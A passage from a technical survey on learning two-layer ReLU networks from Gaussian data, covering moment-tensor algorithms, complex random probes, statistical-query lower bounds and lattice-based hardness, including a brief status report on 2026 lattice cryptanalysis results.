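a_1 q(w_1)² + … + a_k q(w_k)²

The matrix has rank at most k, but there are many more than k independent polynomials of degree ℓ. Most of them must therefore vanish on all the weights, and the data show which ones.

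*Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves that a small number of points can cover the region where all these polynomials are close to zero. These points serve as candidate weights for the fitted function. The running time is poly(dk/ε) + (2kℓ/ε)^{O(ℓ²k^{1/ℓ})}, where ℓ can be chosen. For ℓ = 1, the exponent is of order k. For ℓ close to log k, the factor k^{1/ℓ} is a constant and the exponent is of order log²k. With 100 neurons, log²k is about 21, compared with k² = 10,000 for the subspace search. Bounds whose exponent grows like a power of a logarithm are called quasi-polynomial. The fitted function also combines quasi-polynomially many ReLUs.

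### High-order moments without their entries

For d = 50, a tensor of order 20 has about 10³⁴ entries. Diakonikolas and Kane avoid writing such tensors down in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, in its 2025 version. The network has only k neurons, so the powers w_i^{⊗j} span at most k of the d^j available dimensions. One can find those dimensions one order at a time. Zheng gives a simple form of the recursion:

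1. Start from k tensors of order j − 1 whose span nearly contains every w_i^{⊗(j−1)}.
2. Multiply each of them by each of the d coordinate vectors. Since w_i^{⊗j} = w_i^{⊗(j−1)} ⊗ w_i, the kd products nearly span every w_i^{⊗j}.
3. Estimate the moment of order 2j between these products, which is a kd × kd matrix, and keep its k leading eigenvectors.

For d = 50 and k = 10, no matrix is larger than 500 × 500. The errors of the successive stages add rather than multiply.

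Step 3 requires products of Hermite tensors with tensors stored in this nested form. We can compute them by adding i times an independent standard normal vector Z to the input x and averaging over Z. In one dimension, E[(x + iZ)²] = x² − 1 and E[(x + iZ)⁴] = x⁴ − 6x² + 3, which are the Hermite polynomials of orders two and four. In general, we evaluate an ordinary polynomial at x + iZ and average, without expanding the Hermite tensor.

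The number of samples no longer grows like d^j, but it still grows exponentially with the order j. The 2025 algorithm needs high orders because it approximates the whole target function by a polynomial. The part of a ReLU's mean square above order m shrinks only like m^{−3/2}, so a root-mean-square error of ε requires an order of about ε^{−4/3}, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, that is 22 for ε = 0.1 and 464 for ε = 0.01. The running time is poly(d, k) · 2^{poly(1/ε)}.

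### Two algorithms from October 2026

Two concurrent papers, by Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) and by Zheng, gave the first algorithms that are polynomial in all of d, k and 1/ε. Both use moments of order proportional to log(k/ε), but only to find rough directions for the weights, which they then improve by other means. Because the order is logarithmic, computation that is exponential in it is still polynomial in k/ε.

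| Algorithm | Running time | Fitted function |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^{O(k²)} | k positive ReLUs |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^{O(log²k)} | Quasi-polynomially many positive ReLUs |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2025) | poly(d, k) · 2^{poly(1/ε)} | A polynomial |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) | poly(d, k, 1/ε) | A linear function and at most k absolute values |
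| Zheng | poly(d, k, 1/ε) | At most k + min(k, d) positive ReLUs |

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) first fixes the scale. The average label is (a_1 + … + a_k)/√(2π), so one can estimate the total output weight and divide the labels by a slightly larger number. After that, neurons with output weights below about ε/(4k) are negligible, and only the heavier ones matter. The steps are:

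1. Estimate g = E[yx] and subtract g·x from the labels.
2. Contract a high-order moment with many random vectors, called probes, and collect the leading eigenvectors as candidate directions.
3. Test every candidate and discard those that are not close to any weight.
4. Discard candidates that nearly coincide with others, so that at most k remain.
5. Replace each remaining candidate by a list of better ones and return to step 3, until the angles are small enough.
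6. Fit the coefficients.

Since g = ½(a_1w_1 + … + a_kw_k), the first step leaves

y − g·x = ½(a_1|w_1·x| + … + a_k|w_k·x|)

Replacing w_i by −w_i doesn't change this function, so the directions are needed only up to sign.

### A random probe picks out a cluster

Take the moment of order 2p + 2, divide it by c_{2p+2}, and contract 2p of its indices with a vector u. The result is the matrix

a_1(u·w_1)^{2p} w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_k(u·w_k)^{2p} w_kw_kᵀ

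For p = 1, the one-output recovery method uses the same matrix. Higher powers exaggerate differences between the neurons. If a_1 = a_2, u·w_1 = 0.6 and u·w_2 = 0.3, the coefficients differ by a factor of 4 at power 2 and by a factor of 1,024 at power 10, so at power 10 the leading eigenvector is almost exactly w_1.

Near-parallel weights are no longer a problem. If w_3 is close to w_1, then u·w_3 is close to u·w_1, so the probe amplifies both terms. The two rank-one matrices point in almost the same direction, so the leading eigenvector is close to both weights. The probe only has to suppress the weights far from w_1 and w_3.

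Each probe favours one cluster, so the algorithm draws many probes. With high probability, for every heavy neuron the resulting list contains a vector r with |r·w_i| ≥ 0.99, so r is within about 8 degrees of w_i or −w_i. The list also contains useless vectors, which the algorithm does not identify at this stage.

The proof requires only polynomially many probes, but its constants make that number impractically large. With the largest separation constant the proof allows, the guaranteed probability that a single probe succeeds is only λ/k raised to a power of about 5 × 10¹⁰, where λ is the smallest output weight of interest. This bound is very pessimistic. For ten perpendicular weights and the complex probes described next, a direct calculation shows that in 40% of draws one neuron's squared inner product with the probe is at least 1.5 times every other's. At p = 10, this becomes a factor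 of at least 58. On average, about 70 probes would then be needed to single out each of the ten neurons at least once.

### Why the probes are complex

A real unit vector drawn at random in k dimensions has an inner product of about 1/√k with each weight, so the coefficients above are of order k^{−p}. For k = 10 and p = 10 this is 10^{−10}, and the number of samples needed to detect a signal grows as the inverse square of its size. Since p has to grow with log(k/ε), the number of samples is quasi-polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) start with this version, which needs d² k^{O(log(k/λ))} samples.

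Longer probes enlarge both the signal and the sampling error, and for real probes the error can grow much faster. In the smallest case, T is a matrix whose squared entries sum to one, and the probe u has standard normal entries. If T is the signal wwᵀ, the mean square of uᵀTu is 3. If T is I/√d, a form that sampling error can take, the mean square is d + 2, or 52 for d = 50.

Now let u = r + ir′, where r and r′ are independent standard normal vectors. The mean square of |uᵀTu| is 8 in both cases. In general, the mean square is 2^m m! for every symmetric tensor of order m and norm one, so on average a complex probe doesn't amplify errors more than the signal. For real probes with d = 50 and m = 10, the mean square for a tensor built from identity matrices is about 1,500 times that of the signal.

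The algorithm contracts p indices with u and the other p with the complex conjugate of u. The coefficients are then a_i|u·w_i|^{2p}, which are real and positive. With the compression described above, polynomially many samples suffice.

### Zooming in on a candidate

Suppose a candidate v is within an angle R of a weight w. To improve it, one needs the direction of w′, the part of w perpendicular to v. The algorithm finds this direction by running the probe step again on selected samples. It keeps a sample with probability

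exp(−½(1/γ² − 1)(v·x)²)

where γ is a small number. This keeps a fraction γ of all samples, mostly those with v·x close to zero. Dividing the coordinate along v by γ makes the kept inputs standard normal again. The labels still come from a sum of ReLUs, but w has become γ(v·w)v + w′.

For example, if w is 10 degrees from v, then w′ has length 0.17 and the part along v has length 0.98. With γ = 0.01, the part along v shrinks to 0.01, and the new weight points within about 3 degrees of w′, but this loses 99% of the samples.

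The probe step returns a list of vectors, at least one of which has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the direction of w′, up to sign. For each vector r in the list, the algorithm rotates v by 0.8R towards r and, separately, towards −r. One of the results, or v itself, is within 0.6R of w. Three repetitions reduce this bound to 0.22R, and the testing and pruning afterwards loosen it to 0.65R, so each round multiplies the bound by 0.65. The bound on the angle starts at 78 degrees, and 17 rounds bring it below 0.001 radians.

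This selection of samples also helps to separate similar neurons. If two neurons are 10 degrees apart and v points halfway between them, then setting γ = tan 5° ≈ 0.087 makes the two new weights perpendicular, each with length 0.12. The method keeps 8.7% of the samples, and the signal is eight times weaker while the noise stays the same, so it needs about 750 times as many samples as for two perpendicular neurons. For small angles θ this factor grows like 1/θ³, the same rate as in the lower bound for any method with noisy labels. A moment method that has merged two neurons could use this step without the rest of the algorithm. Other neurons would make the step less efficient, because their outputs stay at full size and act like extra noise.

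### Testing, pruning and fitting

Each refinement produces many vectors, most of them useless. To test a vector v, one averages the label times a one-dimensional Hermite polynomial of even order m:

E[y He_m(v·x)]/c_m = a_1(v·w_1)^m + … + a_k(v·w_k)^m

At m = 100, a neuron 10 degrees from v contributes about 110 times as much to the sum as one with the same output weight at 20 degrees. If the sum is too small, no neuron with a large output weight is close to v, and the algorithm discards v. The order m has to grow like 1/r² to resolve an angle r. Such high orders are feasible because the polynomial depends only on the number v·x, so its variance doesn't grow with d.

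Each vector that passes is close to some weight, but many may be close to the same one. The algorithm goes through them and keeps a vector only if it is far enough from all those already kept. Two kept vectors can't be close to the same weight, so at most k remain. Without this step, the list would grow by a polynomial factor in every round, and after log(k/ε) rounds its length would no longer be polynomial.

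Finally, the algorithm chooses coefficients α_j ≥ 0 that minimise the average of

(y − g·x − ½ Σ_j α_j|v_j·x|)²

This problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima. If one v_j stands for several neurons, its coefficient is close to the sum of their output weights.

Independent label noise with mean zero and finite variance increases the complexity by a polynomial factor. Neither 2026 paper reports an experiment, and the constants in both proofs are far too large for a direct implementation.

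### What Zheng's algorithms guarantee

Zheng finds the rough directions by contracting the compressed tensor one index at a time, each time with a random vector drawn from a distribution that favours directions in which the remaining tensor is large. After many contractions, the matrix that is left usually has one dominant eigenvector. For a neuron with output weight a_i above a threshold τ, a run ends up close to that neuron with probability at least a_i/3, and far from every neuron with probability at most τ/100. About (1/τ) log k runs therefore find all the neurons above the threshold, many fewer than the other proof allows for. However, the proof needs a moment of very high order, about 10¹⁵ for ten neurons and τ = 0.01 with the constants it uses.

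If the average label at each x is the output of a positive network with total output weight at most one, the complexity is (1 + s²) times a polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Here ε bounds the mean squared error itself, δ is the probability of failure, and s² is the noise variance averaged over the inputs.

The fit starts with two neurons, v_j and −v_j, for each of the k recovered directions. If their coefficients are b and b′, the pair computes ½(b + b′)|v_j·x| + ½(b − b′)v_j·x. When the v_j are linearly dependent, we can change the differences b − b′, keeping each b + b′ fixed, so that the linear parts still have the same sum and the function is unchanged. We do this until one coefficient reaches zero, then remove that neuron. We repeat this until the directions that still have two neurons are linearly independent, which leaves at most k + min(k, d) neurons for d inputs. The bound is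 20 for ten neurons and 50 inputs, and 110 for 100 neurons and ten inputs.

For normal inputs, the average product of two ReLU neurons has a closed form. For unit weights with inner product r, it is

(√(1 − r²) + (π − arccos r) r)/(2π)

The regression therefore needs data only for the products of neurons and labels. The formula also gives the distance between two fitted networks. To make failure unlikely, one can therefore run the algorithm several times and, without further samples, choose a network that is close to more than half of the others.

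A second algorithm covers labels that no positive network explains exactly. Let D be the mean squared distance between the average label and the closest positive network with k neurons and total output weight at most one. The algorithm returns a positive network with O(k log(2/ε)) neurons and a mean squared error of at most

s² + C k³ log^{9/2}(2k/ε) D + ε

where C is a constant. The noise variance enters only once, as it would for the best possible predictor. The factor in front of D is large. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01 it is 9 million even if C = 1. The target's mean square is at most ½, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 10^{−7}. In practice, this covers labels that are almost exactly those of a positive network.

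Zheng also proves a guarantee about the weights. For any threshold τ and any radius r below 0.1, the algorithm returns at most k unit vectors. Every neuron with output weight at least τ is within distance r of one of them, and every returned vector is within r/3 of some neuron, counting v and −v as the same. The algorithm's complexity is polynomial in 1/τ and 1/r.

If every output weight is at least τ and every two directions are more than 4r/3 apart, the algorithm also recovers the neurons' directions. It returns exactly one vector per neuron, each accurate to r/3. The weight vectors need not be linearly independent, so when the output weights are positive, the algorithm can recover the directions of more neurons than inputs in polynomial time. It may not determine the signs. For the three neurons (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) from the first section, it would find the three lines, but no method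 can find the signs.

### Output weights of both signs

Moments can vanish when some output weights are positive and others are negative. For example, suppose four neurons in the plane have weights at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees and output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. The weights at 0 and 90 degrees contribute the identity matrix to M_2/c_2, and the other two contribute minus the identity, so M_2 is zero. The subspace search then can't start, although the network isn't linear. The fourth-order moment still reveals these neurons, but in larger networks higher moments can vanish too. The tests in the 2026 algorithms also fail, because a sum of positive and negative terms can be small even when some of the terms are large.

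Such cancellation needs dependent weights. Otherwise the tensor methods for one output work with either sign.

Without conditions on the weights, every known algorithm for random samples takes time exponential in k. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), a 2023 paper gave the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k, and two 2024 papers reduced the running time to (dk/ε)^{O(k²)} and (dk/ε)^{O(k)}. For ten neurons, 50 inputs and ε = 0.1, the last bound is about 10³⁷ if the constant in the exponent is 1. A 2022 algorithm for ReLU networks of any depth without biases also runs in time polynomial in d, but exponential in the network's size and in 1/ε.

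The problem is much easier when the learner can choose the inputs and get the network's exact output at each. In this setting, a 2021 algorithm learns two-layer networks with biases and output weights of both signs in time polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and bounds on the size of the weights.

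## Limits on what any efficient method can do

Without conditions on the weights, no known algorithm learns networks with output weights of both signs from random samples in time polynomial in k, and lower bounds help to explain why. No one can yet prove outright that such a learning problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, so the known results either assume that some other problem is hard or restrict what the algorithm may do with the data. Each result also covers only certain networks, inputs and noise levels. Most of them concern prediction, but they also apply to parameter recovery, because accurate weights give accurate predictions.

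### Inputs chosen to be difficult

A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, which almost nobody believes possible. The NP-hardness result of Bakshi and colleagues for two neurons and arbitrary inputs holds whether or not the output weights are known.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a network with two neurons and output weights 1 must fit the label 1 at e_i and −e_i for every i, where e_i is the input that is 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. If p and q are the i-th entries of the two weight vectors, then φ(p) + φ(q) = 1 and φ(−p) + φ(−q) = 1, so one of p and q is 1 and the other is −1. The second weight vector is therefore the negative of the first, and the network computes |s·x| for some vector s with entries ±1.

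We also require the label 1 at e_i + e_j + e_l for each triple (i, j, l) in a list. The network's output at such a point is |s_i + s_j + s_l|, which is 3 if the three signs agree and 1 otherwise. Fitting the labels therefore means dividing the coordinates into two groups so that no listed triple falls entirely within one group. This is the set splitting problem, which is NP-complete.

With standard normal inputs, the same network is easy to learn. Its second-order moment M_2 is a multiple of ssᵀ, so the leading eigenvector gives s. Proving hardness for Gaussian inputs needs other arguments, because the hardness proof relies on writing down the labels without knowing a solution, and the label at a random input is |s·x|, which can't be computed without knowing s.

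### Tensors with too many terms

Many moment methods end by splitting a tensor into rank-one pieces. In 2018, Marco Mondelli and Andrea Montanari showed that for some networks this step is unavoidable. Their main example has Gaussian inputs, random weights, output weights of 1 and the activation a_0 + a_1 t + a_3 t³. Apart from the constant and linear terms, the network's output is a_3 times the sum of the (w_i·x)³, which depends on the weights only through the tensor

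T = w_1^{⊗3} + … + w_k^{⊗3}

Anyone who has T can generate as many samples as they like by evaluating it at random inputs. A fast learner that returned the weights would therefore decompose T quickly.

The best known polynomial-time methods can decompose random tensors of this kind with up to about d^{3/2} terms. The tensor contains enough information to recover many more, since it has about d³/6 distinct entries and there are only kd unknown weights. If no polynomial-time method does substantially better, then when k is well inside the range from d^{3/2} to d², no such method can find weights that predict better than always guessing the average label. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that range is 1,000 to 10,000 neurons.

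This hardness applies only to methods that return weights. For prediction, one can use least squares to fit a general cubic polynomial, which has 176,851 coefficients for 100 inputs. The hardness also depends on the cubic activation, which makes all moments above order three zero. Mondelli and Montanari extend the result to higher-degree polynomial activations, but a ReLU has non-zero moments at every even order. Awasthi and colleagues use these higher orders when there are more neurons than inputs.

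### Learners that see only averages

In the correlational statistical query (CSQ) model, the learner submits functions instead of seeing samples. For each function h(x) with mean square at most one, it receives the average E[y h(x)] with an error of up to τ. The learner knows the input distribution and can choose each h based on earlier answers. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so τ = 0.001 corresponds to about a million samples.

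Two papers from 2020 proved superpolynomial lower bounds in this model for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and output weights of both signs. One is the paper by Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues that introduced the subspace search. The other is *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, by Goel, Gollakota and colleagues. Both papers construct networks whose low-order moments are all zero.

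Goel, Gollakota and colleagues build a network f_S that depends only on a set S of m inputs, with m even. It has one neuron for each of the 2^m ways to assign a sign to every input in S. The neuron's weights are these signs divided by √m, and its output weight is the product of the signs. Changing the sign of any one input in S changes the sign of f_S. For a different set T of the same size, some input lies in S but not in T, and changing its sign reverses the sign of f_S without changing f_T, so E[f_S f_T] = 0.

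The lower bound follows by counting. If the functions are scaled so that each has mean square one, then for any query h, the squares of the averages E[f_S h] over all S add up to at most one. So at most 1/τ² functions have an average above τ in absolute value. Since 0 is an acceptable answer for all the others, the query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With 1,000 inputs and m = 10, the network has 1,024 neurons and there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets. At τ = 0.001, a learner would need about 10¹⁷ queries to find the right one. In general, the number of queries grows like d to a power proportional to log k.

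Moment methods face the same obstacle. An entry of the order-l moment is non-zero only if its index contains every input in S an odd number of times, so all moments below order m are zero. For m = 10, the first non-zero moment has 10³⁰ entries.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues prove a stronger lower bound using networks whose weights are evenly spaced around a circle in a hidden plane, with output weights alternating between 1 and −1. With eight neurons, the network consists of the four neurons from the previous section's example, whose M_2 is zero, together with their negatives. The order of the first non-zero moment grows in proportion to the number of neurons k, and so does the exponent of d in the lower bound. The fastest known algorithm for mixed signs runs in time (dk/ε)^{O(k)}, which has an exponent of the same form.

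Both families have linearly dependent weights and output weights of both signs, so neither contradicts the guarantees for the tensor methods or for the algorithms that assume positive output weights.

### Which methods the bounds cover

The CSQ bounds apply to any method in which the label enters each average only once, multiplied by a function of the input.

| Method | How it uses the label | Covered by the CSQ bounds |
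|---|---|---|
| Tensor methods for one output | Once per average | Yes |
| Gradient descent on the squared error, with new samples at each step | Once per average | Yes |
| 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues for positive weights | Once per average | Yes |
| Pure-neuron test | Products of two labels | No |
| Kernel method of Damian and colleagues | A function of two labels | No |
| Exact solving from on–off patterns | Exact zeros of label combinations | No |

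Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) conclude that their algorithm does not immediately extend to mixed signs because it fits the CSQ model. Gradient descent that reuses its samples can avoid the bounds because its weights already depend on the labels, so the next gradient contains products of labels.

Squared labels are enough to overcome the hardness of both families. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = cf(x) for c > 0, which implies that the diagonal entries of E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] add up to 2E[f²]. This sum is positive unless the network is zero everywhere, and label noise of constant variance doesn't change it. For the 1,024-neuron network with output weights ±1, E[f²] is about 2.1. By symmetry, the diagonal entry is about 0.42 for each of the ten inputs in S and zero for the other 990, so 1,000 averages, one per diagonal entry, can identify S in place of the 10¹⁷ queries.

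Lower bounds for general statistical queries, which can use any bounded function of x and y, may be unattainable when the labels are exact real values. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) attributes this observation to Vempala and Wilmes. A single query can test many candidates at once. Suppose there are 10²³ candidate functions, and any two agree only on a negligible set of inputs. A query can measure how often y equals the value at x of some function in the first half of the list. The answer is 1 if the true function is in that half and 0 otherwise, so repeatedly halving the list finds it in 77 queries. Evaluating such a query would take far too long, but the model counts only queries. The method fails with label noise, because y then matches none of the candidates exactly.

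Damian and colleagues prove that methods computing low-degree polynomials of the data need at least about d^{q/2} samples. For ReLU networks this bound is only of order d, which is no more than the number of samples needed anyway to determine the unknown weights. The difficulty for ReLU networks therefore comes from the growth of k, not of d.

### Noisy labels and lattices

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) rules out every polynomial-time method, however it uses the labels, for ReLU networks with biases and output weights of both signs. The inputs are standard normal, and the labels have small independent normal noise.

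Their assumption comes from cryptography. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of d linearly independent vectors. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest non-zero vector has length less than a given t or at least αt. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a quantum one, solves GapSVP for any α polynomial in d.

An earlier result connects lattices to Gaussian data. Draw x from the standard normal distribution, fix a hidden unit vector w, and let z be γ w·x plus a little noise, keeping only the fractional part. If γ is at least 2√d, then a polynomial-time method that tells such pairs (x, z) from pairs with a completely random z would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP. Li and colleagues turn a network learner into such a method:

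1. Replace z by ψ(z), where ψ is a triangle wave with period 1 that runs between −¼ and ¼.
2. Add normal noise, large enough to bury the noise already in z.
3. Train the learner on some of the resulting pairs.
4. Measure its error on the rest, and compare it with its error on labels made from a random z.

If z came from a hidden direction, the labels are ψ(γ w·x) plus Gaussian noise, and the learner's error is lower than on random labels. If z was random, the two errors are about the same.

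The learner is only guaranteed to work on networks, so ψ has to be a network. Between −R and R, a network with 4R + 2 ReLU neurons reproduces the wave exactly, with biases at the corners and output weights of 1, −1, 2 and −2. For 50 inputs, γ is 14.1. Since |w·x| exceeds 4 for only about one in 16,000 inputs, R = 57 is enough for most samples, which gives 230 neurons. The theorem covers widths that grow faster than √(d log d). For these networks, it rules out even weak learning, which requires a squared error only 1/poly(d) lower than that of always predicting the average label.

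All 230 neurons have parallel weights, so only the direction w is unknown. With unlimited computing time, one could find w by trying all directions on a fine grid. But the moments give little information about w, because about 98.6% of the wave's mean square comes from sin(2πγ w·x), and nearly all of that lies in Hermite orders between 7,500 and 8,300.

Li and colleagues' theorem holds for noise as small as any inverse polynomial in d. An earlier result of the same kind needed noise chosen by an adversary. They extend the theorem to much smaller noise under a stronger assumption about GapSVP, but not to exponentially small noise. The theorem may not hold there, because a lattice algorithm can learn a single neuron with a cosine activation when its labels are almost exact.

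### The lattice assumption in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, that solves certain problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time. These lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient, whereas GapSVP, as Li and colleagues use it, concerns arbitrary lattices. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems and that its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also regards general lattice problems as apparently unbroken.

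One of the accompanying papers even supports the hardness result. According to Huxiu's *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (2026), it gives a quantum reduction from finding a short lattice vector to GapSVP and a related problem, learning with errors (LWE), which is to solve linear equations with small errors. GapSVP concerns only the length of the shortest vector, so a reduction from the search problem is further evidence that GapSVP and LWE are hard.

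Other attacks in 2026 do apply to unstructured problems, but their running times are far from polynomial. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves LWE with n unknowns in time 2^{Θ(n/ln ln n)} for some ranges of the modulus and the error. At n = 1,000, ln ln n is about 1.9, so the exponent is roughly half of n if the hidden constant is 1. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, which ChatGPT wrote with his prompting, uses a new tensor-contraction theorem to derive slightly subexponential classical attacks, including one on unstructured LWE.

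In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in other parts of internet cryptography. Anthropic (2026) states that these are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the American post-quantum standards. The assumption behind the hardness theorem therefore stands as of early December 2026. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for arbitrary lattices would greatly reduce the theorem's practical significance, though it would not formally contradict the assumption.

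### Networks without biases, and deeper ones

The proof by Li and colleagues needs biases. Without them, f(cx) = cf(x) for c > 0, so f is linear along every ray from the origin and can't approximate a wave. The CSQ bounds cover networks without biases, but they don't apply to methods that square the labels. So for mixed signs without biases, there is no known algorithm polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, and no proof that rules one out. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) still listed this case as open in October.

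*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* proves that networks with a second hidden layer are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs even when the labels are exact, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. Learning with rounding is a variant of LWE that rounds the right-hand sides to a coarse grid instead of adding random errors, so every label is an exact function of the input. An earlier proof needed three hidden layers. The 2022 paper also proves a lower bound for general statistical queries, the first for ReLU networks of any depth in this setting.

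### Choosing the inputs

All these results assume that the learner receives random samples or averages over them. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives the previous section's polynomial-time algorithm for learners that choose their inputs.

Along a straight line, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. The first section's example with output weights 2 and 5 computes f(x) = 2φ(x_1) + 5φ(x_1 + x_2). On the line x = (t, 1), it has kinks at t = −1 and t = 0. Repeatedly halving an interval can locate them, because the value at the midpoint of an interval without kinks is the average of the values at its ends. The change in f over a small step in each coordinate then gives the gradient, which is (0, 0) before the first kink, (5, 5) between the two and (7, 5) after the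 second. The gradient jumps by (5, 5) at the first kink and (2, 0) at the second, which are a_2w_2 and a_1w_1.

If a neuron switches off instead of on, the jump has the opposite sign, so each weight vector is at first known only up to sign. Kinks that nearly coincide are harder to separate, but the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka still guarantees accurate predictions without any condition on the weights.

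The triangle-wave network is much easier to learn when the learner can choose its inputs. For 50 inputs, the wave repeats every 0.07 along the hidden direction, while two random samples are typically about 10 apart, so comparing neighbouring samples doesn't reveal the slope. A learner that can choose its inputs needs only a starting point and a tiny step from it along each of the 50 axes. Unless there is a kink between these points, dividing the changes in output by the step size gives the gradient, ±γw, which reveals the hidden direction. This works for a network that answers queries through an interface, but not for a fixed dataset.
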